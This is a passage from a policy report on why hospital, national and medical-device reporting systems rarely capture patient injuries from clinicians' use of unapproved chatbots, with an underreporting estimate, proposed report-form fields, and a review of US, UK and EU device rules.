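These barriers could leave a hospital unaware of almost all injuries from chatbots. The following estimate is for a hospital with 1,000 clinicians, and most of its inputs are assumptions chosen to show the calculation.

| Input | Value | Evidence or assumption | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1,000 | Assumption | 1,000 clinicians |
| Share using unapproved chatbots for patients | 10% | Evidence, from a survey of unapproved AI tools of all kinds | 100 users |
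| Clinical questions per user | 200 | Assumption | 20,000 questions |
| Answers that are dangerous | 1% | Assumption | 200 answers |
| Dangerous answers followed | 20% | Assumption, with loose support from experiments | 40 decisions |
| Followed answers that injure a patient | 10% | Assumption | 4 patients |
| Injuries that the hospital captures | 50% | Evidence, from hospital harm in general | 2 captured injuries |
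| Captured injuries whose reports name the chatbot | 5% | Assumption | 0.1 reports |

On these figures, four patients are injured each year and a report naming a chatbot arrives once every ten years on average.

Experimental support for the 20% figure is indirect. Wolters Kluwer (2026) cites a 2023 study in which radiologists' rate of missed abnormalities rose from 2.7% to between 20.7% and 33% when an AI tool wrongly indicated that nothing was abnormal. Clinicians may treat a dose suggested by a chatbot differently from an AI tool's reading of an image. The 1% figure for dangerous answers is lower than any rate in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but that benchmark used harder cases than most everyday questions.

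Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, changing one of them changes the result in proportion. Each row below changes only the input named.

| Change | Injuries a year | Average wait for a report naming a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 years |
| 50% of clinicians use unapproved chatbots | 20 | 2 years |
| 0.1% of answers are dangerous | 0.4 | 100 years |
| 3% of answers are dangerous | 12 | About 3 years |
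| The hospital captures 35% of injuries | 4 | About 14 years |
| 50% of reports name the chatbot | 4 | 1 year |

The last row shows that an amnesty or a standard interview question could make reports ten times as frequent while the number of injuries stays the same. A hospital that introduces either measure should not mistake the increase in reports for a new danger.

The estimate also implies that an absence of reports is weak evidence that no patients were harmed. If reports arrive independently and the expected number is *λ*, the chance of receiving none is e^(−*λ*). With 0.1 reports expected a year, a hospital where four patients are injured in a year has a 90% chance of receiving no reports that year. Over ten years, with about 40 patients injured, the chance of receiving none is 37%.

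A hospital that receives no reports can still put an upper limit on the number of injuries if it knows how often injuries lead to a report. When no reports arrive, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the expected number of reports was no more than three. In the original estimate, 50% of injuries are reported and 5% of those reports name the chatbot, so only 2.5% of injuries produce a report naming it. A year without such a report therefore puts the upper limit at 120 injuries. If half of the reports named the chatbot, the limit would be 12.

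Pooling data from several hospitals makes a count of zero reports more informative. One hundred such hospitals would together average ten reports a year, and the chance of receiving none in a year would be about one in 22,000. A zero would then be strong evidence that at least one input was too high, but it would not show which. Chatbots might injure fewer patients than assumed, or clinicians might name them less often than the assumed 5% of the time.

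Reporting near misses would provide more data. In the original estimate, clinicians don't follow 160 of the 200 dangerous answers. If they recognised and reported 5% of those, the hospital would receive eight reports a year, and no doctor would have to admit injuring a patient.

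## Hospital and national patient safety reporting systems

Clinicians who decide to name a chatbot need a place on the report form to do so. That detail must then remain in the report through hospital review and transfer to an outside database before anyone can compare the event with similar ones elsewhere.

### From the hospital form to an outside database and back

Suppose the nurse in the morphine case files a report at the end of the shift. A typical form has a list of event types, a scale for the severity of harm and a box for a description, so the nurse picks "medication error" and describes the sedation. A manager or patient safety officer reviews the report, talks to the people involved, and adds causes and planned improvements. The hospital sends a copy to the state or national database, if there is one. Analysts look for patterns across hospitals and send advice back through newsletters,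 alerts or direct contact.

The nurse can't mention the chatbot in the description because only the doctor knows about it. The chatbot's use is more likely to come up during the review, when the hospital may already have sent the first version of the report to the national system. Somebody then has to correct both the hospital's record and the national one. England's national service allows later corrections. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* advises staff who are in doubt to record an incident with the information they have and update it later.

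Some American hospitals are adding ways to record AI's involvement to their patient safety reporting forms. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes two of them. MedStar Health's system lets staff indicate that a safety problem may involve AI. Duke Health is introducing a flag for events in which an AI tool or other algorithm played a part, and has opened an inbox for AI problems that don't affect safety.

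Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's human factors centre, called his own hospital group's mechanism "a weak solution" because staff may attribute a problem caused by AI to something else. This is less of an obstacle with an unapproved chatbot, because the doctor who typed the question knows that AI was involved. Use of the flag then depends mainly on whether the doctor is willing to tick it.

At Duke, clinicians who understand AI help review flagged events alongside the people accountable for the tool. Nobody at Duke is accountable for ChatGPT on a doctor's phone, so reviewers would have to assess events involving it without an accountable person's help.

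Ratwani also cited simulations in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message. Only the remaining 25% could have reported the error as a near miss.

### Pennsylvania's search for AI events

Pennsylvania has the largest patient safety database of its kind in the United States. It holds more than 5.8 million reports, over 5.3 million of them in its acute care section, according to *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026). Hospitals, outpatient surgery centres, birthing centres and abortion facilities added 326,672 reports to that section in 2025, and 96.4% came from hospitals. An error in a family doctor's office would not normally appear there.

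State law divides the reports into two classes. A serious event causes death or an unanticipated injury that needs additional care. Other events, including near misses, are incidents. Facilities must report both classes, according to Jones, who directs data science for the state's Patient Safety Authority. Her interviewer in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data* notes that it is unusual for a state to collect reports of events that cause no harm. About 13,000 of the 2025 reports (4%) concerned serious events. The morphine overdose would probably count as one, because the patient needed naloxone.

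Analysts need reports of harmless events to compare how often different kinds of events cause serious injury. By including them, Jones's team found that falls around the day of discharge were more than two and a half times as likely to cause serious injury as falls at other times in a hospital stay. With enough marked reports, analysts could test whether medication errors involving chatbots injure patients more often than other medication errors.

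Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, searched the database for events that AI had caused and for events that it had helped to prevent or detect. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), where Taylor is a research scientist, published the findings in its October newsletter. Taylor calls the work a preliminary exploration of a limited sample. He doesn't report the number of AI events or his search terms, so others cannot repeat the search or calculate a rate from its result.

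AI in these reports mostly monitored patients who might leave their beds, interpreted data from patient monitors, read medical images or took dictation for notes. It was usually a safeguard. In many reports, AI detected an important finding that a person had missed on an image. In others, it warned that a patient was about to get up, but staff could not reach the bed before the patient fell.

Taylor found "very few" reports that described AI as a cause or contributing factor. In some, the AI had misread an image. In another type of event, a new monitoring program produced so many notifications that staff reportedly took longer to find an urgent one. None of the uses he lists involves a clinician asking a general chatbot a question.

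He warns that the true number may be higher. Analysts can overlook AI if the reporter doesn't mention "artificial intelligence", "AI" or the product's name. Reporters may not know that a device contains AI, or may not understand how it contributed. If a clinician follows a poor recommendation, the mistake may go unnoticed until much later.

The biggest of these problems for unapproved chatbots is probably that a report may not name the chatbot. A doctor might write "looked up the conversion" and mean ChatGPT, a textbook or a website. Searches can also return false matches, because "AI" is a common medical abbreviation for aortic insufficiency, a leaking heart valve, and Claude is a first name.

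Jones thinks language models could find reports that keyword searches miss, because these models can recognise a concept in different wordings. A model might find a report containing "the app on my phone gave me the dose", although it could not identify which app the doctor meant.

Some events are never reported. Jones asks whether a clinician who rejects an unsuitable recommendation from an AI tool has witnessed an event, and suggests that many clinicians see such rejections as a normal part of working with AI. Many of these cases would count as near misses.

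Taylor's small count is compatible both with chatbots rarely causing harm and with reporters rarely mentioning them. Suppose one in 10,000 of the 2025 reports, or about 33, concerned an event involving a general chatbot. If 5% of those named the chatbot, as in the earlier estimate for one hospital, a perfect keyword search of all the state's reports would find one or two.

The Patient Safety Authority now asks facilities to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description, name the software or device, and explain the context, contributing factors and outcome. Hospitals can do this without changing any software, but it relies on each reporter remembering the advice at the end of a shift.

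### England's national service

NHS England runs a national database called Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). According to NHS England's *Patient Safety Event Data Quarterly Publication* (2026), people recorded 829,300 events between January and March 2026, of which 804,069 were patient safety incidents. Most records come from hospitals' own reporting software, but staff, patients and the public can also record events directly.

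*AI and Patient Safety*, published by RLDatix, a company that sells incident-reporting software, summarises a conference discussion. One speaker, Clive Flashman of Patient Safety Learning, argued that LFPSE puts AI incidents only under generic "IT issues", alongside broken laptops and failed servers, so nobody can distinguish harm related to AI from other IT issues.

In June, NHS England (2026) published a flowchart of the service's questions, which largely supports the first part of his claim. Reporters choose what was involved in an incident, such as medications, devices, or IT systems or software. The flowchart has no separate question about AI, so a general chatbot fits best under IT systems or software.

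But his conclusion is too strong. Anyone who chooses that category then answers questions about the kind of system, its manufacturer and its version number. A careful reporter could enter a chatbot, OpenAI and the model's name, and an analyst could search for them. The flowchart doesn't list the possible answers about the kind of system, so AI may even be one of them.

Two more questions on this branch could help get a reported problem corrected. Reporters can enter a reference number if they have already told the supplier about the problem, which would link the hospital's record to a complaint to the developer. They can also leave an email address so that NHS England's digital team can follow up.

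In the morphine case, though, staff would probably not reach those questions, because they would choose medications, name hydromorphone and record that the patient received too much. The questions on the medication branch cover how the overdose happened, but none is specifically about where the prescriber found the dose. Reporters can select both medications and IT systems, but a doctor who used a phone may not think of it as an IT system. The chatbot would then appear only in the free-text description, if at all.

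The categories are broad because NHS England uses them mainly to route records to partner organisations and select follow-up questions. Most reporters choose "none of the above". A published count of IT incidents would therefore be a poor measure of chatbot errors, even if it included every one.

England's incident data are weakest for general practice, where chatbots may already be common. Only 573 of 6,235 GP practices recorded any incidents in the quarter, for a total of 1,554. At that rate, the average across all practices is about one incident per practice per year. One in four British GPs in the January 2025 survey had used generative AI in clinical practice, so many of their errors with it would be unlikely to reach the national database.

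Hospital figures also depend on local reporting habits. General hospital trusts recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days, and NHS England warns that a low rate may reflect poor recording rather than safe care. Two hospitals with the same number of chatbot errors could report very different totals.

In 79% of NHS trusts, the typical incident reaches LFPSE on the day it happens, so doctors could answer a question about AI on the form while the chatbot conversation is still easy to find. But changes to the form spread slowly. In early 2026, NHS trusts and primary care providers used the newest version of the questions for only 18.3% of their incidents. If NHS England added an AI question in the next version, low counts in the first few years would partly reflect how few hospitals had installed it.

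### ECRI's reporting network

ECRI, the non-profit that publishes the hazard list, offers a way to report that doesn't depend on a hospital's own form. Its Problem Reporting Network has taken reports about medical devices and other health technology since 1972, free of charge and in confidence. In August 2026, ECRI added a pathway for AI errors, including those caught before they reach a patient. It invites reports from individual clinicians as well as hospitals.

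ECRI's clinical and engineering staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. This could matter to clinicians who have stopped reporting because nobody replied. If the investigators identify a safety risk, ECRI sends a hazard report to the manufacturers, care providers and regulators concerned. This could alert a developer to a dangerous answer that the hospital would have had no reason to send it.

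ECRI invites reports of any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error. The invitation sets no condition about approval and mentions personal chatbots among the AI tools now in use, so the morphine doctor could probably send a report. However, ECRI does not say outright whether it accepts reports about tools that a hospital never approved. Stating on the form that approval doesn't matter would remove the doubt. It would also help to state whether ECRI might tell the doctor's employer.

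The network is separate from the patient safety organization that ECRI runs with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices. That organization has gathered more than eight million reports. A clinician worried about a lawsuit should ask which of the two will receive the report, because the 2005 Act's legal protection applies to patient safety organizations.

To support the expansion, ECRI published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. The survey asked whether they had seen an AI output in the past year they believed was incorrect or misleading.

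| Answer | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 31% | 38 |
| No | 34% | 42 |
| Unsure | 35% | 43 |

In addition, 9%, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. These answers don't give a rate of harm because ECRI did not count the patients or decisions involved. Leaders also hear about many errors second-hand, and the survey covered all kinds of AI. Respondents had most often encountered note-taking tools (37%), while 31% had encountered clinical assistants or chatbots based on language models.

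The survey's most informative result is that more than a third of respondents, whose job is to know about safety problems, were unsure whether they had encountered a wrong AI output in a whole year. A hospital that receives no AI reports may well be just as unsure whether such errors have occurred there.

### US guidance and a cancelled federal programme

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals and other care providers, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, issued guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025. The guidance encourages organisations to report AI safety events voluntarily and without identifying details, for example through patient safety organizations. It is for organisations that choose and deploy AI tools, so it offers little help with chatbots they don't know about.

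The Joint Commission is also changing its list of sentinel events, the serious events whose causes hospitals must investigate. *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026), by the Joint Commission and National Quality Forum, sets out a revised list of 28 events for use from January 2027. The Joint Commission will add three events about violence against staff. Reporting sentinel events to the Joint Commission remains voluntary.

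AI does not appear in any of the 28 events. The closest match for the morphine case is serious harm associated with a medication error. The list defines serious harm as death, a need for major intervention, or difficulty with everyday activities, so a patient who recovers on the ward after naloxone might not qualify. More than 30 states use all or part of the National Quality Forum's list in their own reporting programmes, which can therefore have the same gaps.

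Adding "AI error" as a 29th event would not solve the problem, because most entries on the list describe what happened to the patient, while a chatbot is a possible cause of many different events. A wrong dose, a missed diagnosis and a discharge letter without a warning would belong under separate headings, and each would need a mark showing that AI was involved.

The US government had planned to collect such information centrally. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the health department to set up an AI safety programme with patient safety organizations within a year. The programme was to develop a common way to identify clinical errors caused by AI in healthcare settings, and to specify a central repository for tracking incidents that harmed people. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. When ECRI expanded its network 19 months later, it noted that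 no central system for healthcare tracked how often AI tools gave wrong outputs or how often those outputs reached patients.

The programme might not have captured the morphine case anyway. The order referred to AI "deployed in healthcare settings", and officials would have had to decide whether that included a chatbot on a doctor's own phone. They would also have depended on the same hospital reports that leave chatbots out.

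### The UK commission and the ambient voice inquiry

The UK is moving towards more central oversight of healthcare AI, mainly for products that count as medical devices. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates those devices, set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules.

In early 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare spoke with 117 people from 31 professional and healthcare organisations. Participants said that the ability to capture incidents and near misses involving AI was limited. They were also unsure whether existing rules covered general-purpose and generative AI, and saw this as a gap in accountability.

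Eight organisations, mostly companies working on healthcare AI, discussed remedies at a separate meeting. They thought the Yellow Card scheme, which people use to report problems with medicines and devices to the MHRA, was poorly suited to AI. They suggested building reporting into electronic health records and requiring AI products to keep logs, because reports from clinicians alone would not be enough. A hospital can require logs in its contract with a supplier, but it has no contract covering a doctor's personal ChatGPT account.

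The commission published its final recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) lists continuous monitoring of AI devices in use, stronger enforcement powers, and a way for the public to look up a specific AI device's safety information, including adverse incidents. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the commission wants better information sharing and an improved Yellow Card scheme. The government has accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

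A public search tool would make it much easier to compare incidents between hospitals. As the MHRA describes it, however, the tool would cover AI-enabled medical devices. Someone searching for a general chatbot might find nothing because no regulator treats it as a device, and could mistake the empty result for a good safety record. The search page should state which products it leaves out.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety problems in England, is examining ambient voice technology, AI tools that listen to a consultation, transcribe it, and draft notes or letters. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* describes the inquiry, which covers how the technology has harmed or may harm patients, what risks it brings, and who is accountable for its safety. The inquiry focuses on adults in acute hospital care, and HSSIB expects to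 publish its report in summer 2027.

Before opening the inquiry, HSSIB found signs that the processes for recognising and reporting AI incidents were too immature to give confidence that anyone was identifying new risks. This is a concern for chatbots too, because hospitals seem to struggle to report problems even with note-taking tools, which they often know they have bought.

The inquiry could also produce a method for investigating chatbot incidents, because HSSIB will use a framework developed for AI systems in general. Voice tools and chatbots also share a regulatory problem. HTN reports that, under current rules, the MHRA does not regulate some voice products as medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters, or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Chatbot incidents may be harder to investigate, however, because a doctor may take only a number from a chatbot,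 whereas a voice tool leaves a draft that an investigator can compare with the final note.

### Form fields that would make chatbots searchable

A reporting form needs one question about AI that everyone sees, whatever type of event they report. If the question appears only after someone selects "IT systems", staff who report a wrong dose or a missed diagnosis won't see it. The question should give examples, such as a chatbot, a note-taking tool or an alert in the record system, because people use "AI" to mean different things.

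The table shows possible fields and how a hospital might fill them in for the morphine case if the doctor disclosed using the chatbot.

| Field | Possible answers | Morphine case |
|---|---|---|
| Was an AI tool involved? | Yes, no, don't know | Yes |
| What part did it play? | Contributed to the problem, helped to catch it, both, unclear | Contributed |
| Which product? | A list of common products, or "other" with a name | The chatbot's name |
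| Whose account? | Personal, hospital, don't know | Personal |
| What was it used for? | Diagnosis, treatment, dose, letter or note, translation, other | Dose |
| What was wrong with the answer? | False statement, omission, unsuitable for this patient, accepted a mistaken premise, outdated, other | Omission |
| What did the clinician do with it? | Rejected it, changed it, followed it unchanged | Followed it unchanged |
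| Who noticed, and when? | Staff role, before or after it reached the patient | Nurse, after |
| Is the conversation saved? | Yes, no, don't know | Yes |

"Don't know" has to be separate from "no". Otherwise, people like the 35% in ECRI's survey would leave the question blank or enter "no", and analysts would count their events as free of AI. The option for AI that helped catch a problem is there because Pennsylvania's reports more often described AI in that role. Without this option, a hospital could mistake a useful safeguard for a source of harm.

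The form, like the survey questions suggested earlier, leaves out whether the hospital approved the tool, because the safety team can work that out from the product and account.

To save time, the reporter could answer only the questions about AI involvement, product and account, and the reviewer could complete the rest after the interview. For a near miss, a doctor might need to give only those three answers and a sentence about the error. Choosing the product from a list also avoids spelling variations, since a search for "ChatGPT" would miss "chat GPT" in a free-text box.

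Hospitals can add these fields before a state or national body does. Until the outside database has matching fields, reporters should repeat the product's name in the description, because an answer entered in the hospital's own field may be lost when the report is transferred. National bodies could make later comparison easier by agreeing now on the product list and answer choices.

A hospital should also check how many chatbot events the new fields miss. Suppose interviews over six months identify 20 events involving a chatbot, and staff had ticked the AI question for eight of them. Staff would have flagged 40% of the 20 events, so the hospital should expect the real total to be at least two and a half times the number of ticked forms.

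## Medical device reporting and the question of intended purpose

Medical device law can make a chatbot's developer investigate a dangerous answer, which a hospital can't do even with better report forms. The law requires makers to evaluate complaints about their devices and to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the regulator. These duties apply only to medical devices, and developers don't sell general chatbots as medical devices.

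### Who must report in the United States

According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" must report. User facilities include hospitals, nursing homes, surgical centres and outpatient clinics, but not physicians' offices.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
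| Manufacturer | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction, as above | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
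| User facility | Summary of the year's reports | FDA | 1 January |

All the deadlines except the last are counted from the day the reporter becomes aware of the event. For a hospital, that is the day its medical personnel become aware, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. The hospital's ten days can therefore start when a doctor learns that a device contributed to an injury, even if no manager knows.

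Those covered by the reporting rules must report harm, even without proof, if they have information that reasonably suggests a device may have caused or contributed to it. User error counts as a possible factor, so a hospital could not decline to report just because the doctor should have checked the chatbot's answer.

If the chatbot in the morphine case were a device, the overdose would probably count as a serious injury, since the patient's breathing had slowed enough to need naloxone. The hospital would have to notify the chatbot's maker, which would have to notify the FDA. If a pharmacist had caught the dose in time, the hospital would not have had to report it, because user facilities don't have to report malfunctions.

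A manufacturer must also evaluate every complaint, in any form, about a device's safety or performance. If ChatGPT were a device, a doctor's message to OpenAI about a wrong dose would be such a complaint.

Clinicians, patients and relatives may report voluntarily to the FDA through its MedWatch programme. The FDA encourages them to report use errors as well as serious adverse events, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

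### Why a general chatbot usually falls outside

US law defines a medical device partly by how its maker intends people to use it. Software can be a device if a company intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, even when similar software with another purpose is not. For example, a spreadsheet that a company sells for calculating insulin doses could be a device, although a general spreadsheet program is not.

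Under its regulation on intended use, the FDA considers objective evidence of the maker's intent, including advertising, labels, the product's design, the circumstances in which the company distributes it, and uses that the company knows about. If the FDA has authorised a device, the maker's knowledge that clinicians also use it for something else is not enough by itself to establish a new intended use. General chatbots have no authorisation, so this rule doesn't protect their developers.

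### The exclusion for clinical decision support

Some software for clinicians is not a device even though it helps with diagnosis or treatment. Congress created this exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that this guidance replaced the 2022 version on 6 January. Software has to meet four criteria:

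- Its maker does not intend it to process medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment. A tool for interpreting X-rays would fail.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record, a clinical study or a guideline.
- It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

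The 2026 guidance is more lenient towards tools that give only one recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will now use "enforcement discretion" if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. The agency does not plan to enforce device rules against such a tool, even if it legally remains a device.

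The change fits the morphine case poorly. The chatbot gave one dose, 4 mg, but a prescriber who applied the usual reduction could reasonably have chosen anything from 2 to 3 mg. The answer also left out that a reduction was normal, so the doctor had little to review. The criteria concern what the maker intends the software to do, so one poor answer would not settle the product's status.

The exclusion covers only tools that support health professionals. Software that gives similar advice to patients and caregivers is generally a device, according to the training organisation CITI Program. OpenAI may therefore have a stronger case for excluding ChatGPT for Clinicians than for excluding its consumer health feature, although a wrong dose from the clinicians' version is more likely to end up in a prescription. If the clinicians' version meets the four criteria, OpenAI has no duty to file device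 reports about it.

### The rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. The maker's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation determine the intended purpose. The regulation therefore gives the maker's words more weight than US law does.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice help to show which products count as medical devices. Both concern the older device directive, which defined devices similarly. In *Brain Products* (2012), the court held that a system for recording electrical activity in the brain is not a medical device if its maker does not intend it for a medical purpose. In *Snitem* (2017), it held that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a device. A program sold for converting a particular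 patient's opioid dose would probably be a device too, but a general chatbot that can do the same calculation probably would not be, unless its developer promotes it for that purpose.

This weakens the Swedish researchers' argument that ChatGPT is unauthorised because it has not passed a conformity assessment. The regulation requires that assessment only for devices, so the lack of one matters only if ChatGPT is a device.

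If a product is a medical device, its maker must normally report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. EU law requires member states to encourage clinicians to report, and some go further. Germany, for example, makes it mandatory for professional users to report suspected serious incidents.

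British law also relies on the maker's stated purpose, and since June 2025 makers in Great Britain have had similar reporting deadlines. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules. In a 2023 blog post, the MHRA wrote that a language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer intends it only for general purposes and makes no medical claims, but likely to be one if the developer adapts or promotes it for medical purposes. OpenAI's hospital and clinician products are closer to the second description than its ordinary chatbot.

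### The argument that health chatbots are already devices

In their essay for the Petrie-Flom Center, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that OpenAI's consumer health product, ChatGPT Health, already meets the US definition. Their argument has five premises:

1. A product that meets the legal definition of a device falls under the FDA's authority, and its maker is responsible for complying.
2. One function intended for diagnosis or prevention can be enough, even if other functions only support a healthy lifestyle.
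3. A disclaimer does not settle the intended use, because the FDA may also consider the product's design and how customers actually use it.
4. People will use ChatGPT Health to find out what is wrong with them without paying for a doctor's visit.
5. If the product lacks safeguards against that use, the gap is an intentional part of its design.

Martin and Peile conclude that the product's intended use includes diagnosis, so it is a device.

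The first premise is uncontroversial. The second needs a qualification, because the FDA can regulate a device function without treating the rest of the product as a device. The FDA's regulation supports the third. The fourth is plausible, but Martin and Peile assume it without measuring it.

The fifth premise is the weakest. A company can know about a use and fail to prevent it without having designed the product for it. Makers of kitchen scales may know that some customers weigh medicines on them, but that does not make the scales medical devices.

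Elsewhere in their essay, Martin and Peile point out that ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to a user's own health records, unlike a general reference site such as WebMD. This is better evidence of intended purpose than missing safeguards, which show only what OpenAI failed to prevent, because OpenAI built the product to do it. OpenAI could reply that a tool can help patients understand their test results and prepare for appointments without diagnosing them. Whether that reply holds may depend on what ChatGPT Health does when a user describes symptoms and asks what is causing them.

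Martin and Peile also argue that the FDA should be required to act. That would change policy, because US courts usually let agencies decide which violations to pursue. The FDA could accept that ChatGPT Health is a device and still choose not to enforce the rules.

The argument is much weaker for an ordinary chatbot. OpenAI knows that people ask ordinary ChatGPT about their health, but people also use it to write code, plan holidays and draft letters. If knowledge of medical use and a lack of safeguards were enough to make a product a medical device, search engines would be medical devices too. The argument is more defensible if it covers only products and features built for health.

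Even that version would be hard to apply to an incident if the doctor could not say whether the answer came from the health feature or from ordinary ChatGPT.

OpenAI describes ChatGPT for Clinicians as a tool for reasoning through possible diagnoses, so nobody has to infer a medical purpose from missing safeguards. Any dispute over its device status would be about the exclusion for decision support. The argument for device status is weakest for a general chatbot on a personal phone, which is what the morphine doctor used.

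Luis Gil Abinader, a patient advocate at Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Regulating every general chatbot as a medical device would probably require a new law, because the current definition of a device depends on a medical purpose.

### MAUDE and its planned replacement

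The FDA publishes device reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. The agency receives over two million such reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Each record can include the product's name, the date, a description of the event, the harm to the patient and standard codes for what went wrong. The FDA removes the names of the reporter and the facility before publication.

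MAUDE's fields suit physical products better than chatbots. A record can include a lot number, an expiry date and whether the device went back to its maker for examination. MAUDE has no separate fields for the question a clinician typed, the answer, or whose account they used, so a reporter would have to put these details in the description.

The problem codes are no more specific. None of the 40 most common codes in recent reports refers to AI (FDA, 2026). An unsafe dose suggested by a chatbot might go under "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", which appeared about 157,000 times in reports received between April and August, or under "Computer Software Problem", which appeared almost 12,000 times. Neither code would distinguish a chatbot from other products.

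The FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) in March 2026 to replace the *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. The agency planned for AEMS to combine seven databases and publish reports as they arrive. MAUDE was due to move by the end of May, according to the FDA's announcement, but in July it was still online with monthly updates, and the agency still said its data would be transferred during 2026.

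AEMS should make patterns easier to find. MAUDE searches cover only the past ten years and return at most 500 records, according to Boldrick and Fitzgerald's *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction* (2026). Morgan Lewis, in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), expects AEMS to include device reports from as early as 1986 and to chart them. The firm also notes that the new system does not change who has to report, so it will not by itself bring in reports about general chatbots.

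Neither database can show how often a device harms patients. The FDA warns that many events go unreported, that reports can be inaccurate, and that it does not know how often people use each device. A product with 100 reports may be safer than one with ten if people use it 1,000 times as often.

### What researchers found in reports about AI devices

Two studies of older reports about authorised devices showed how hard it is to identify AI's part in an event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) tested whether such reports could support the AI safety programme that President Biden had ordered. The researchers reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to the AI, while 148 (34%) contained too little information to decide. The AI could therefore have played a part in anywhere from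 25% to 60% of the reported events.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out to examine adverse event reports for about 950 devices. Their final dataset contained 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the adverse events, compared with about 85% for the same number of devices without AI.

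Two products, a blood glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues caution that these products are not necessarily the least safe. People may use them more often, or their makers may report more diligently.

Reports about AI devices also lacked more information than device reports in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
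|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The classifications were unreliable too. Two reports recorded a death, but in both cases the person who told the company did not connect the death with the device. Babic and colleagues also argue that "malfunction" poorly describes some AI failures. A model may work as designed but perform badly because the patients it is used on differ from those in its training data. They conclude that the reporting system is not good enough for assessing the safety of AI devices.

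Newer research has found similar problems. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, from September 2025, found 489 reported events involving just 36 devices, about 5% of those it examined. These were 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The review *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports in which 16% described actual harm and 4% a near miss. It also cites a study that found 43 of 903 authorised AI devices had been recalled. The review found no reliable estimate of how often AI harms patients.

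Researchers still have to do much of the sorting by hand. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes searching several regulators' databases and having to screen reports manually because the device naming systems lacked codes for AI. It also found that automated language analysis was not accurate enough.

Some of the reporting defects affect all devices. More than a million reports sent to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022 were late or had missing or invalid dates, according to a study described in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025).

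*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) describes another study, published in November, of reports that cover several events at once. The FDA said it had ended one such scheme in 2019, but continued to allow summaries under exemptions it did not make public. Makers listed the device problem as "insufficient information" in 38% of the summary reports. Mistakenly recording several events as one also left nearly 12,000 adverse events out of the count. Even if a chatbot were classed as a device, its developer's reports could have the same gaps.

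These figures do not show how often general chatbots cause harm. Researchers who start from a list of authorised devices will not find reports about ChatGPT, because it is not on the list. To look for them, they would have to search the descriptions across the whole database, including voluntary reports from clinicians and patients.

### The FDA's discussion paper

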